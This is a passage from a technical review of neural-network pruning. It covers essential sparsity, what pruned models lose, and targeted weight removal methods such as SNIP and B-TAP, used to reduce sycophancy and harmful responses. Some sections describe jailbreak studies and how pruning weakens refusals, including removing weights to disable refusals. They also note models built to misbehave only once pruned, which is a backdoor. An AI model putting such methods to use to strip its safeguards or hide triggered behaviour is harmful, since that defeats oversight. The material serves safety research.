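These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about which neurons the magnitude condition removed. In the methods section, Faumi and Sumanathilaka say they scored each neuron by the size of its incoming weights and removed the lowest-scoring ones. In the results section, they attribute the damage to the loss of the largest neurons. If they did remove the largest, the result fits the usual claim that large weights matter most, but if they removed the smallest, their rule did worse than random choice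 on both tests.

The methods section is the more specific of the two, and the paper consistently describes removing the attention heads with the smallest weights, so the smallest neurons were probably removed too. The perplexity results alone are not enough to confirm this. Magnitude pruning of neurons gave lower perplexity than random pruning at 30% and 50% sparsity, but far higher perplexity at 70% (18,934 against 1,126).

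Even on that reading, the comparison would not isolate the effect of magnitude. The magnitude condition ranked neurons across the whole model, so it could take many from one layer, whereas random removal took the same share from every layer. The score also ignored outgoing weights, so it could rate a neuron with small incoming weights as unimportant even if its outgoing weights were large. For attention heads, the magnitude rule did better than random removal in the names test at 30% sparsity (51.4% against 36.4%).

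Whichever neurons were removed, the result shows that a model can keep the parts that carry out a task and still use them wrongly. All 26 attention heads known to help choose the name were intact after magnitude pruning of 30% of the neurons. But some of those heads, which normally copy the right name into the answer, now attended most to the wrong one. The model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was systematically choosing the wrong name. Perplexity did not reveal this. It was lower for this model (74.6) than for one that had lost 30% of its attention heads at random (140.1), although that model chose the right name more often (36.4% of the time).

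## What a network loses first when its small weights are removed

In the GPT-2 experiment, one skill failed, but perplexity did not show it. The same can happen whenever someone prunes a network to compress it. Such pruning doesn't target any particular behaviour, but some behaviours fail at much lower sparsity than others. If the order in which they fail were predictable, it might be possible to prune just far enough to remove an unwanted behaviour.

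### The sharp drop

As magnitude pruning goes on, a network's performance usually stays nearly level and then falls steeply. Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, call the turning point *essential sparsity*. If E(s) is a model's score on a task after pruning to sparsity *s*, then *s* is the essential sparsity when

E(s) ≥ E(0) − ε and E(s + ρ) < E(0) − ε

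Here ε is the acceptable drop in score, set at 1% in the paper, and ρ is a small amount of further pruning. If a model scores 90% unpruned, 89.3% at 50% sparsity and 88.5% at 52%, its essential sparsity on that task is about 50%. The definition only marks where the drop passes 1%, so even a gently sloping curve has such a point, and how steeply the score falls is a separate finding.

Jaiswal and colleagues removed the smallest weights from several language and image models in a single step, then fine-tuned the remaining weights on each task. They could remove roughly 30–50% of the weights without a significant loss of performance. In BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights, removing the 21.5% closest to zero did not reduce performance on any task. Larger models could not always be pruned further. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT-base reached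 a turning point, after which performance fell much faster, when about 60% of its weights had been removed. OPT-1.3B, which has roughly ten times as many weights, reached it at 40%. The chat model Vicuna-7B also had a turning point on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, without any fine-tuning after pruning.

Very large models can tolerate even less magnitude pruning. According to *SparseGPT* (2023), it could remove only 10% of the weights of OPT-175B and 30% of those of BLOOM-176B before accuracy fell significantly. The SparseGPT method, which uses sample text, reached 60% and 50%, respectively. The point at which accuracy falls therefore depends on how the method scores each weight's importance, as well as on how much redundancy the network has.

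The squares of the removed weights are part of the explanation, because under the conditions described earlier they measure the error in a layer's output. If the weights follow a normal distribution around zero, the smallest 30% contribute 1.5% of the sum of squares, the smallest half 7%, the smallest 70% about 22%, and the smallest 90% about 56%. Removing each further tenth therefore adds more error than removing the one before. But this increase is smooth, so something else must cause the cliff.

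A few parts of the network may fail before the rest. *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) compares networks just before and just after they collapse. In the image network VGG-16, most signals kept their sign up to 94% sparsity, but many had flipped by 99.5%. In another comparison, the network collapsed between 64% and 71% sparsity, and the extra pruning in that range fell almost entirely on two types of module. Similarly, damage to one tiny layer caused most of the traffic detector's loss.

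Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, describe the collapse as a phase transition, like the freezing of water. They trained two small networks on handwritten digits and on handwritten Japanese characters, then removed the smallest weights in 5,000 equal steps, retraining after each one. In the four-layer network, accuracy on digits started at 97% and barely changed until less than 1% of the connections remained. On the harder Japanese characters, the decline began earlier and was more gradual, with a sharp collapse at about 1.2%. Near the collapse, they model accuracy *A* as

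A ∝ (p − p_c)^μ

where *p* is the share of connections left, p_c is the critical share, and μ sets the shape of the fall. Physicists use the same kind of formula for percolation, in which cutting random links in a grid makes little difference until no path crosses it any more. As accuracy collapsed, the networks also began to sort most images into only a few classes.

Pesce and colleagues suggest that this behaviour is universal, but two small networks are weak evidence for that. In one of their four combinations of network and data, the results were too noisy to estimate μ reliably. They also needed retraining to reach very high sparsities, and performance fell quickly without it. Language models pruned in one shot collapse at much lower sparsities.

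Once enough weights are removed that accuracy collapses, the network loses nearly all its abilities together, so pruning that far is useless for removing one behaviour. Any selective loss has to occur with less pruning, while the average score is still high.

### Images that pruned networks get wrong

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such early losses in image networks. They used magnitude pruning, applied gradually during training, and trained 30 networks at each sparsity to separate the effect of pruning from ordinary variation between training runs. They counted how many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes changed in accuracy by significantly more or less than the average. They also counted the images for which the most common label from the 30 pruned networks differed from that of the 30 unpruned ones.

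| Share of weights removed | None | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.68% | 76.46% | 75.87% | 75.02% | 72.60% |
| Classes significantly affected | – | 68 | 170 | 372 | 637 |
| Images with a different label | – | 1,819 | 2,193 | 3,073 | 5,136 |

At 70% sparsity, overall accuracy had fallen by less than two points, but more than a third of the classes had shifted significantly. Some classes did better than average, but the losses were larger than the gains. On CIFAR-10, a simpler set of images with ten classes, pruning never significantly affected more than two classes.

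The figures for 30% sparsity are weaker evidence of an effect than they seem. Hooker and colleagues counted a class as affected if its p-value was 0.05 or less, which would happen by chance for about 50 of 1,000 classes. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers, which hardly alters a network, changed the labels of 2,019 images, more than pruning 30% of the weights did. Many of those images were probably close calls that any two groups of networks might label differently. At 70% and 90% sparsity, the effect is much too large to be due to chance.

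The images affected by pruning were already hard to classify, and some of the labels that the pruned networks stopped predicting were themselves doubtful. An unpruned network correctly classified only 39.8% of the images affected at 90% sparsity, compared with 81.2% of the others. Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images without telling them which ones pruning had affected. Of the affected images, 43.6% required a choice between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 8.9% of the rest. Affected images were also more likely to show several objects (59.2% against 39.5%) and to have a wrong or inadequate label (20.1% against 8.9%).

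Pruning also made the networks more sensitive to corrupted images. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy on images with added impulse noise (random black and white dots) fell from 42.2% to 25.3%. Accuracy on images with altered brightness fell less, from 69.5% to 64.1%. Hooker and colleagues conclude that large networks use much of their spare capacity to handle unusual cases.

"Forgetting" is a loose term here. The pruned networks were trained separately from the unpruned ones and lost weights during training, so they may never have learned the unusual cases. Language models allow a more direct test, since researchers can prune a trained model and compare it with the unpruned version.

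### Facts, examples in the prompt and reasoning

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared two abilities that most tasks combine: recalling facts from training and using information in the prompt (*in-context learning*). They pruned OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights, mainly using SparseGPT, and repeated the tests with Wanda. They did not use plain magnitude pruning.

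In the fact-recall tests, the models had to answer questions without any source text. Other tests supplied a text containing the answer, or a text with a made-up answer that contradicted what the model had learned. In the last group, the prompt gave 32 examples of a rule that sorts lists of four numbers into classes, and the model had to apply the rule to a new list. For each test, Jin and colleagues found the highest sparsity at which average accuracy across four models stayed within 5% of its original value:

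| Test | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, no source text | 30% |
| WebQuestions, no source text | 40% |
| TriviaQA, with source text | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, with source text | 60% |
| DisentQA, source text contradicts training | 70% |
| Linear rule from examples | 60% |
| Rule computed by a small neural network | 60% |
| Decision tree from examples | 70% |

Fact recall fails before rule learning. This pattern held when Jin and colleagues made the linear rule much harder by using longer lists, so the rule-learning tests were not just too easy to reveal damage. Pruned models sometimes did better than the originals at following a text that contradicted their training, perhaps because they retained less conflicting information. OPT-30B, for example, improved by 9.7%.

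The same pattern appeared in unpruned models of different sizes. Going from OPT-30B to OPT-13B reduced accuracy on fact recall by more than 5%, while even OPT-6.7B stayed within 5% of OPT-30B's accuracy when the prompt contained the source text. This suggests that having fewer weights harms fact recall, whether the model was pruned or built smaller. Jin and colleagues conjecture that storing more facts takes more weights, whereas one small mechanism may handle many kinds of in-context learning.

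The pattern is less consistent in newer models. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, after Wanda pruned half its weights, kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 76.8% to 19.5%, while Qwen-2.5-7B's fell only from 86.7% to 75.8%.

The knowledge tests in these results are multiple-choice, so a model can score points by guessing, which may make knowledge seem to hold up better than it does. On MMLU, Llama's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, a loss of about a third. But guessing among four answers gives 25%, and the margin above guessing fell from 36.4 points to 15.6, a loss of 57%. Jin and colleagues used a harder test, in which models had to produce the answer themselves. Reasoning over many steps is also fragile, because a model that gets each step right 95%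 of the time gets ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with several kinds of compression, including magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, the models still knew famous facts best after moderate pruning, but they lost a larger proportion of the famous facts they had known than of the obscure ones. This differs from the results for images, where atypical examples were lost first. One possible reason is that some correct answers about obscure subjects are lucky guesses, such as a nationality guessed from a surname, which a pruned model can still make. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

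Wu and colleagues also found that accuracy can stay stable while many individual answers change. Under mild compression, including 30% sparsity with Wanda, 22% to 35% of the answers that had been correct became wrong. The models often gave these new wrong answers with moderate confidence, typically a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. So losing a fact through pruning doesn't reliably make a model uncertain about it. At 70% sparsity, Wanda and SparseGPT left the models with almost no correct answers.

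### Refusals

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and users try to get round this with *jailbreaks*, prompts that wrap the request in a role-play or some other pretext. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that a little pruning can make jailbreaks less effective. They combined 225 harmful requests with ten jailbreaks to make 2,250 prompts, which they gave to three models with 7 billion weights each. They pruned only the attention matrices, using Wanda.

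In LLaMA-2 Chat, refusals rose by an average of 8.5% as sparsity increased to 20%. At 30%, the model refused less often than before pruning. Vicuna, which initially refused fewer requests, improved moderately, and Mistral, which refused the fewest, hardly changed. Garbled answers cannot explain the rise, because Hasan and colleagues counted irrelevant or inadequate answers as successful jailbreaks. They suggest that pruning sharpened the attention patterns, so the jailbreak's pretext drew less attention away from the harmful request. Their measure of this effect also peaked at 20%.

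The gain is less clear in their other tests. On a different set of 5,720 jailbreak prompts, LLaMA-2 Chat refused 5,699 before pruning and 5,706 at 20% sparsity. An automated attack succeeded on four of ten requests before pruning, none at 30% sparsity and four at 40%. With ten requests, the result at 30% could easily be chance. All the requests were harmful, so these tests don't measure whether the pruned model also refused more harmless ones.

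Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found that pruning weakened refusals. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they removed half the weights of LLaMA-2 Chat and measured how often it failed to refuse 100 harmful requests. In a second test, they added text designed to defeat refusals. They ran the pruning method Wanda twice, once with ordinary instructions as its sample text and once with harmful requests that the model had refused. The two tests had different set-ups, so results are comparable only within a column.

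| Pruning method | Failed to refuse, plain requests | Failed to refuse, added attack text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 9% |
| Magnitude | 60% | 35% |
| Wanda, ordinary sample text | 17% | 24% |
| Wanda, refusals as sample text | 17% | 13% |

Magnitude pruning did far more harm than Wanda on plain requests, but some of this harm may be general damage to the model. Chhabra and Khalili counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure, including nonsense, and magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity damages LLaMA-2 badly. They also found that the internal signal behind refusal had moved in most of the pruned models, but in none of those compressed by *quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer bits. This might help explain why quantization tends to preserve refusals better, although they compared only nine compressed models.

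Much of the disagreement with Hasan and colleagues probably comes from how much each team removed, and where. In LLaMA-2 7B, the attention matrices hold about a third of the weights in the transformer blocks, so pruning 20% of the attention weights removes less than 7% of the total, compared with 50% in Chhabra and Khalili's experiment. Attention also seems to matter less for refusals than the MLPs do. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that moving the MLP matrices from models trained to refuse into matching models without that training transferred most of the refusal behaviour. Hasan and colleagues pruned only the attention matrices in their main experiment. When they pruned the MLPs or all the layers instead, the model resisted jailbreaks less well than after attention-only pruning.

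Heavier or coarser pruning usually weakens refusals. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), removing whole layers from small language models lowered the refusal rate for unsafe requests in every model family, from 66–97% to 29–51%. The effect of retraining depended on the training data. An unpruned Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on one data mixture reproduced this pattern, while retraining on another, which had no safety examples, produced a model that refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

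Protecting the parts of a network involved in refusals can limit how much pruning weakens them. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) tests this with dynamic pruning, which chooses what to skip separately for each input. At a pruning ratio of 30%, LLaMA-2 Chat accepted 35% of the prompts it should have refused, but only 22% when the method protected the parts involved in refusals.

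Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* that someone can deliberately build a model that behaves normally until a user applies standard pruning, and then misbehaves.

### Bias

The evidence on fairness is just as mixed. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which compression increased errors on under-represented groups, and others in which moderate compression made models fairer. Their own results suggest that the studies disagree partly because changes for different groups can cancel out in an overall score.

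One study used WinoBias, a test of whether a model links occupations to the stereotypical gender. After SparseGPT removed two of every four neighbouring weights in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's overall preference for stereotypes fell by only 2.2 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. For the word "secretary", it fell by 53.1 points. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 14 to 78 points. Chance probably inflated it, since it is one of the most extreme results among many occupations. Larger groups of examples also shifted in opposite directions. Removing 15% of the layers raised the stereotypical preference by about 7 points for male examples and lowered it by about 9 for female ones.

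### The same ranking for every behaviour

These side effects are real, but magnitude pruning can't direct them at a chosen behaviour, because it ranks the weights the same way whichever behaviour one wants to remove. One can choose only how many weights to prune. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that a single magnitude mask serves every task, and that raising the sparsity only adds zeros to those already there.

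Suppose that behaviour A fails at 40% sparsity and behaviour B at 60%. Pruning to 50% removes A and keeps B, but no sparsity level removes B and keeps A. Even pruning to 50% works only because A happens to fail first, and the model is likely to lose many facts as well.

Training a model on a task before pruning changes the ranking of its weights by size very little. Jaiswal and colleagues compared plain magnitude masks with masks from the lottery-ticket procedure, which trains on a task first. At sparsities up to 40%, their cosine similarity was above 96%, while two random masks at 40% sparsity would score about 60%. The masks differed more at higher sparsity, where other abilities are also more likely to fail.

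Restricting pruning to one type of layer gives only crude control over what the network loses. When Jin and colleagues removed 60% of the weights in LLaMA-13B's MLPs, fact recall fell by 14% more than when they removed the same share of its attention weights. Pruning the MLPs this way affects recall of facts in general and can't target particular ones.

Scores that use sample text, however, can rank the weights differently depending on the text. In Chhabra and Khalili's test, using refusals as Wanda's sample text cut failures under attack from 24% to 13%. Von Rad and colleagues improved the reasoning of pruned models by up to 50% by choosing sample text suited to reasoning. But in both cases the sample text helped to protect a behaviour rather than remove one.

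## Scoring weights by their part in one behaviour

When Chhabra and Khalili changed Wanda's sample text, different weights survived pruning. But Wanda measures only how strong a weight's signal is on that text, not whether the signal makes a particular response more or less likely. Targeted pruning must also measure this effect, usually with the gradient. The score multiplies each weight by its gradient on examples of the behaviour, so it still depends partly on the weight's magnitude.

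### From a weight and a gradient to a score

Suppose that a user suggests a wrong answer and the model agrees. The loss for this example is

ℓ = −log p(response | prompt)

where p is the probability that the model gives to that response. The response is unwanted, so the aim is to find weights whose removal would raise the loss.

Setting a weight to zero changes it by −w, and multiplying this change by the gradient ∂ℓ/∂w gives an estimate of the effect on the loss:

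Δ(w) = −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

Removing the weight should make the response less likely if Δ is positive and more likely if Δ is negative. For instance, a rise of 0.12 in the loss multiplies the response's probability by e^−0.12, or about 0.89.

Δ is the first-order term of the Taylor series, which Optimal Brain Damage drops on the assumption that training has brought the gradient to zero. Even if it has, that gradient is an average over all the training data. Different examples give gradients of different signs for the same weight, and these need not cancel over a small set of examples that share one behaviour.

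Das and colleagues kept the term. Under simplifying assumptions, they estimated the cost of removing a weight as

w² ‖x‖² − w g

where ‖x‖ is the size of the weight's input over the sample text and g is the gradient. The w²‖x‖² part is the square of Wanda's score, and −wg is Δ. Only Δ can be negative, so only Δ can separate the weights that support a response from those that make it less likely.

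In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight from input *j* to output *i* is the input x_j multiplied by d_i, the rate at which the loss rises with that output. At each position in the text, the weight therefore adds

−w_ij x_j d_i

to the score. The product w_ij x_j is the weight's contribution to the output. Wanda's score is the overall size of this contribution, and d_i adds how much the contribution matters to this response, and in which direction.

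Unlike magnitude, Δ does not change under the rescaling described earlier, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the weight grows.

A score needs the weight's size as well as its gradient, because removing a weight that is already close to zero changes little, even if its gradient is large. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) examines the fine-tuning of BERT-base and finds that large gradients tend to fall on small weights. The tendency is loose, though, since the smallest 10% of weights did not include all of the weights with the top 0.001% of gradients.

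Researchers can also score weights without gradients. In one experiment, *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) scored each weight by multiplying the signal entering it by the signal leaving it. Removing single weights chosen this way worked much better than removing whole neurons chosen by their activity, but gradients located the right places even more precisely.

### SNIP

The weight-times-gradient score used in targeted pruning comes from Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*. They treated each entry *c* of a pruning mask as a switch, so that the network uses c·w in place of w. Testing every switch separately would take one run of the network per connection, plus one with everything switched on. Lee and colleagues instead let the switches take values between 0 and 1 and calculated how fast the loss changes as a switch begins to close. By the chain rule, with all switches at 1,

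∂L/∂c = w · ∂L/∂w

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this number for every connection. SNIP takes its absolute value and divides by the sum of these absolute values over all connections. The division does not affect the ranking.

Lee and colleagues developed the score for compression. They applied it before training, when the weights had their random starting values, then kept the highest-scoring connections, deleted the rest and trained the remaining network. One batch of 100 or 128 images was enough to score a network. They used the absolute value because, before training, a connection that strongly affects the loss in either direction is worth keeping.

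They also pointed out that the score depends on the examples and the loss, so it picks out the connections that matter for a given task. The score can therefore target one behaviour. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) reuses it to find the weights behind a single feature of an image network. That paper still keeps the high-scoring weights, whereas behaviour removal deletes them.

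### Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, turned the SNIP score into a method for removing a behaviour, which they call Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP). Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used a slightly different version to reduce *sycophancy*, in this case a model's habit of giving way to a user's mistaken belief. Their version works as follows:

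1. Collect a *pruning set* of prompts and responses in which the model shows the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues used 512 multiple-choice examples in which the model had dropped a correct answer after the user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt.
2. Collect a *preservation set* of behaviour to keep. Theirs also had 512 examples, half of them general instructions and half factual questions without any opinion from the user.
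3. For every weight in the four attention matrices and three MLP matrices of each transformer block, calculate the pruning score, which is the average of Δ over the pruning set, and the preservation score, which is the average of |Δ| over the preservation set.
4. In each matrix, protect the weights with the highest preservation scores. Shapira and colleagues protected the top 0.005%, or about 840 weights in a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096.
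5. Rank the remaining weights in each matrix by pruning score, and convert each rank to a percentile.
6. Pool the weights from all the matrices and set those with the highest percentiles to zero, all at the same time. Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 weights from each model.

In symbols, the two scores are

S_prune(w) = E[−w · ∂ℓ/∂w]

S_pres(w) = E[|w · ∂ℓ/∂w|]

where E is the average over the pruning set in the first formula and over the preservation set in the second.

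Orgad and colleagues define the score without the minus sign, so in their paper a negative number marks a weight that supports the behaviour. The two conventions select the same weights. In this report, a positive score means that removing the weight should suppress the behaviour.

The two versions also differ in how they combine the scores. Orgad and colleagues took the top fraction of weights on each score and removed those in the pruning group but not in the preservation group, so the number removed depended on how much the groups overlapped. They chose both fractions by testing the pruned models on held-out examples. Shapira and colleagues excluded the protected weights first, which fixed the number removed at 1,000.

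Step 5 uses percentiles because raw scores can differ in scale between matrices. Percentiles are spread evenly within every matrix, so taking the highest ones from the pool removes about the same share of each matrix, much as the per-layer rule does in magnitude pruning. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 1,000 weights, or about one in seven million, would take roughly eight from each MLP matrix, two or three from each query matrix and at most one or two from each key matrix. Even if only a few layers produced a behaviour, the method would spread the removals over all layers.

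### A worked example

Take five weights from one matrix, with their average gradients on the pruning set. Suppose that weight D also has a high preservation score.

| Weight | Value | Gradient | Pruning score | Predicted effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −0.05 | 0.04 | Weakens the behaviour slightly |
| B | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.12 | Weakens the behaviour |
| C | −1.2 | −0.1 | −0.12 | Strengthens the behaviour |
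| D | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.18 | Weakens the behaviour, but damages others |
| E | 0.02 | 0.1 | −0.002 | Almost none |

The magnitude rule removes E, the weight closest to zero, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. Removing C, the largest weight, would lower the loss on the unwanted responses by about 0.12, making them roughly 13% more likely. The method protects D, which has the highest pruning score, so the targeted rule removes B, which has the next highest, although three of the other four weights are larger than B.

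If the scores were absolute values, B and C would tie at 0.12. Only the sign shows whether removing a weight suppresses the behaviour or strengthens it.

### Why one score keeps its sign and the other does not

Orgad and colleagues tested this difference by removing weights with the opposite sign, which should have been suppressing harmful responses. The models became more harmful, as expected from the score, and the researchers used this method to disable refusals.

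Averaging signed scores can hide damage to behaviour that should be preserved. Suppose that removing a weight would raise the loss by 0.2 on one harmless example and lower it by 0.2 on another. The signed average is zero, so the weight looks safe to remove, but the average of the absolute values is 0.2. Even a lower loss on a harmless example means that the model's behaviour has changed. Orgad and colleagues add that signed scores are more sensitive to noise. They compared the possible combinations and found that signed scores for removal and absolute scores for protection gave the best balance between reducing harm and keeping other abilities.

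The absolute score takes more computation than the signed score. The average of the signed scores equals the score computed from the average loss, so one gradient for the whole pruning set is enough. The absolute score takes absolute values before averaging, which requires a separate gradient for each example.

### What the examples have in common

A gradient on sycophantic answers reflects everything the model did to produce them, including reading English, understanding a multiple-choice question, recalling facts and replying with a letter. The pruning score alone cannot separate these abilities from sycophancy, so the preservation set has to include examples that use them. Shapira and colleagues therefore included factual questions from the same sources as the pruning set, but without the user's opinion. They also varied the wording of that opinion and placed it either in the original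 question or in a follow-up, to avoid selecting weights that respond to one phrase.

Formatting can also distort the scores. Chat models normally receive text with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Orgad and colleagues found that scores worked much better when they left these markers out, even though the models perform best with them in normal use. They suspect that, with the markers, the scores identify weights that process the format instead of weights that produce harmful content.

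Shapira and colleagues tested how much the selection depends on the particular examples by repeating it with newly sampled pruning and preservation sets. On average, two selections shared 70% of their 1,000 weights in Qwen2.5-7B and 85% in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas two random selections of that size would almost never share any. The researchers also selected weights using trivia questions that contained no opinions. At most 1% of these weights were also in the sycophancy selection, so the method had not simply found the weights needed to recall facts.

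### What the estimate leaves out

Δ assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from the weight's current value to zero. It also treats each weight as if it were the only one removed. Shapira and colleagues write out the next terms of the Taylor series to show what these assumptions ignore. If R is the set of removed weights, the loss on the pruning set changes by approximately

Σ S_prune(w) + ½ Σ w² h_ww + ½ Σ_{w≠v} w v h_wv

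where all the sums run over weights in R. B-TAP uses only the first sum.

The middle sum corrects for curvature. Weight B in the example has a value of 0.3 and a score of 0.12. If its curvature h on the pruning set is −2, the correction is ½ × (−2) × 0.09 = −0.09, and removing B raises the loss by 0.03. If its curvature is 2, removing it raises the loss by 0.21.

The last sum contains the *cross terms*, one for each pair of removed weights in each order. Suppose that one weight feeds its signal into another, and that the loss changes linearly with the resulting signal. Each weight has a score of 0.12, because removing either one blocks the signal. Adding the scores predicts a rise of 0.24, but the true rise is 0.12, because removing the second weight has no further effect. The cross terms correct the prediction by adding −0.12. A method that ignores them may use some of its 1,000 allowed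 removals on paths that are already broken.

The opposite error occurs when two weights carry the same signal in parallel and the model needs only one of them. Each might score only 0.01, because the model can still use the other. If the cross terms for the pair add up to 0.30, removing both raises the loss by 0.32, ignoring the curvature of each weight. B-TAP would probably remove neither, because it ranks weights by their individual scores.

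Language models contain backups of this kind. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) cites work on attention heads that take over a task when other heads fail, and on later layers that compensate for damage to earlier ones. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a weight has no part in a behaviour.

Removing only 1,000 weights limits the number of possible interactions, but Shapira and colleagues point out that the ignored terms may still be large. A few of the selected weights may have very high curvature. Removing even one weight can do serious damage, as with the super weights described earlier. Protection is incomplete because the preservation score relies on the same straight-line estimate. Setting a weight to zero can still do harm even if its gradient on the preservation set is small.

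Responses that the model was less sure of also have more influence on the estimate. When the model is almost certain of a response, the loss can hardly fall any further, so its gradient is close to zero. If the behaviour works differently when the model is confident, the pruning score may largely miss this.

One possible remedy is to remove a few weights at a time and recalculate the scores after each round, as iterative magnitude pruning does. Shapira and colleagues calculated the scores only once, on the original model. They used the scores to choose which weights to remove, then measured success by testing the model with those weights set to zero.

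### Comparing targeted removal with random removal

If a behaviour weakens after 1,000 weights are pruned, removing any other 1,000 might have had the same effect. A *magnitude-matched random control* tests this. Shapira and colleagues sorted the weights of each matrix into ten equal groups by magnitude and counted the targeted weights in each group. From each group, they then picked the same number of other weights at random and set those to zero in a fresh copy of the model.

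The control rules out three explanations for a difference between the two pruned models: the number of weights removed, the matrices they came from and, approximately, their size. The targeted weights are likely to be larger than average because a weight's value is a factor in its score, so the control needs to match their size. It also needs to match their matrices because some parts of a model are more fragile than others.

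Removing weights at random had almost no effect. Shapira and colleagues ran 12 tests on each of two models, and random pruning never changed the share of answers that gave way to the user by more than 0.5 percentage points. Targeted pruning cut that share by 17 to 38 points. Orgad and colleagues found that random pruning left harmful responses and general abilities at about their original levels in three models.

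The sycophancy experiment matched random weights to the targeted ones only roughly by size. If the weights in a matrix follow a normal distribution, the largest tenth range in size from 1.6 standard deviations to more than 5, so the targeted weights could be much larger than random ones from the same group. Orgad and colleagues matched sizes more closely by dividing the targeted weights into 20 groups by size and drawing random weights from the same ranges. Removing the random weights still did almost nothing, so size is unlikely to explain their results.

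Even a well-matched random control is easy to beat, since nearly all of a large model's weights can be removed individually with little effect. Orgad and colleagues therefore added a harder comparison, in which they left the top-ranked weights in place and removed a similar number from the next part of the ranking. This also reduced harmful responses, but consistently less than removing the top-ranked weights did. The difference was modest in Llama-3.1-8B and larger in the two Qwen models. In Llama, removing the lower-ranked weights also did more damage to instruction following. The order of the ranking is therefore informative, although the behaviour also depends on weights below the very top.

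Neither control shows that the removed weights serve only the chosen behaviour. Removing weights that the model needs for all its writing would also do more damage than removing random ones. Ruling that out requires testing the model's other abilities.

### Ranking weights by how far fine-tuning moved them

If fine-tuning added the behaviour and someone has kept the earlier model, there is a simpler score:

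M(w) = |w_after − w_before|

Scoring weights by how much they changed during training needs no examples or gradients. However, the largest changes may not show where the model stores what it learned, because in the LoRA experiment described earlier, models could learn a task without the positions that had changed most in an earlier run.

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested the idea by *grafting*. They started with the model from before fine-tuning and copied in the fine-tuned values of a few chosen weights:

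grafted model = γ ⊙ θ_after + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_before

Here θ stands for all the weights, and the mask γ is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the others. If the grafted model can do the new task, the chosen changes are enough to produce the skill.

Panigrahi and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which fine-tuned weights to copy, either taking those that had moved furthest or using a mask trained to preserve the skill. The trained mask did much better when they copied only a small share of the weights. In RoBERTa-base, a small language model, copying fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the total, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on every task. The grafted model scored 92.4% on film-review sentiment, against 92.3% for the fully fine-tuned model, and 84.7% against 88.0% on matching questions to passages that answer them.

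Movement was still a useful starting point. Panigrahi and colleagues began their search from the weights that had moved most, and many of these stayed in the final mask. In *Localize-and-Stitch*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) recovered 99% of fine-tuned performance with a trained mask covering 1% of the weights. Choosing weights by movement typically took a larger region, though 5% was enough for their purposes. The recommended setting for TIES, an earlier method, is to keep the top 20%.

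B-TAP examines only the seven large matrices in each block, so it would miss many of the weights in the trained masks, however important they were. In RoBERTa-base, most of these weights belonged to the *LayerNorm* parts, which rescale signals between the larger matrices.

Weights can also move far without having much effect. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) describes training Qwen models on mathematics while allowing only selected weights to change. Randomly selected weights moved about as far as carefully chosen ones, but training them barely changed the model's predictions. *PRISM* (2026) reports something similar for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Training two different versions of a model produced changes of nearly the same size and spread but different final performance. The location of the changes probably mattered more than their size.

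The number of weights that count as changed also depends heavily on the definition of change. In *PRISM*, about 1.5% of the weights had moved by more than 1% after 20 training steps, and 5–6% after 960. *What Broke & Why* (2026) instead sets the threshold at 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights in each matrix. By that measure, no weights had changed in either of two models after reinforcement learning. A fixed threshold can therefore select no weights, and the paper recommends taking a set share, such as the 5% or 10% that moved most.

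The method also requires a trustworthy copy of the earlier model, which people who suspect a backdoor in a downloaded model often lack. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) warns that harmless fine-tuning also leaves unusually large changes, so even with a clean copy, finding such changes does not prove that anyone tampered with the model.

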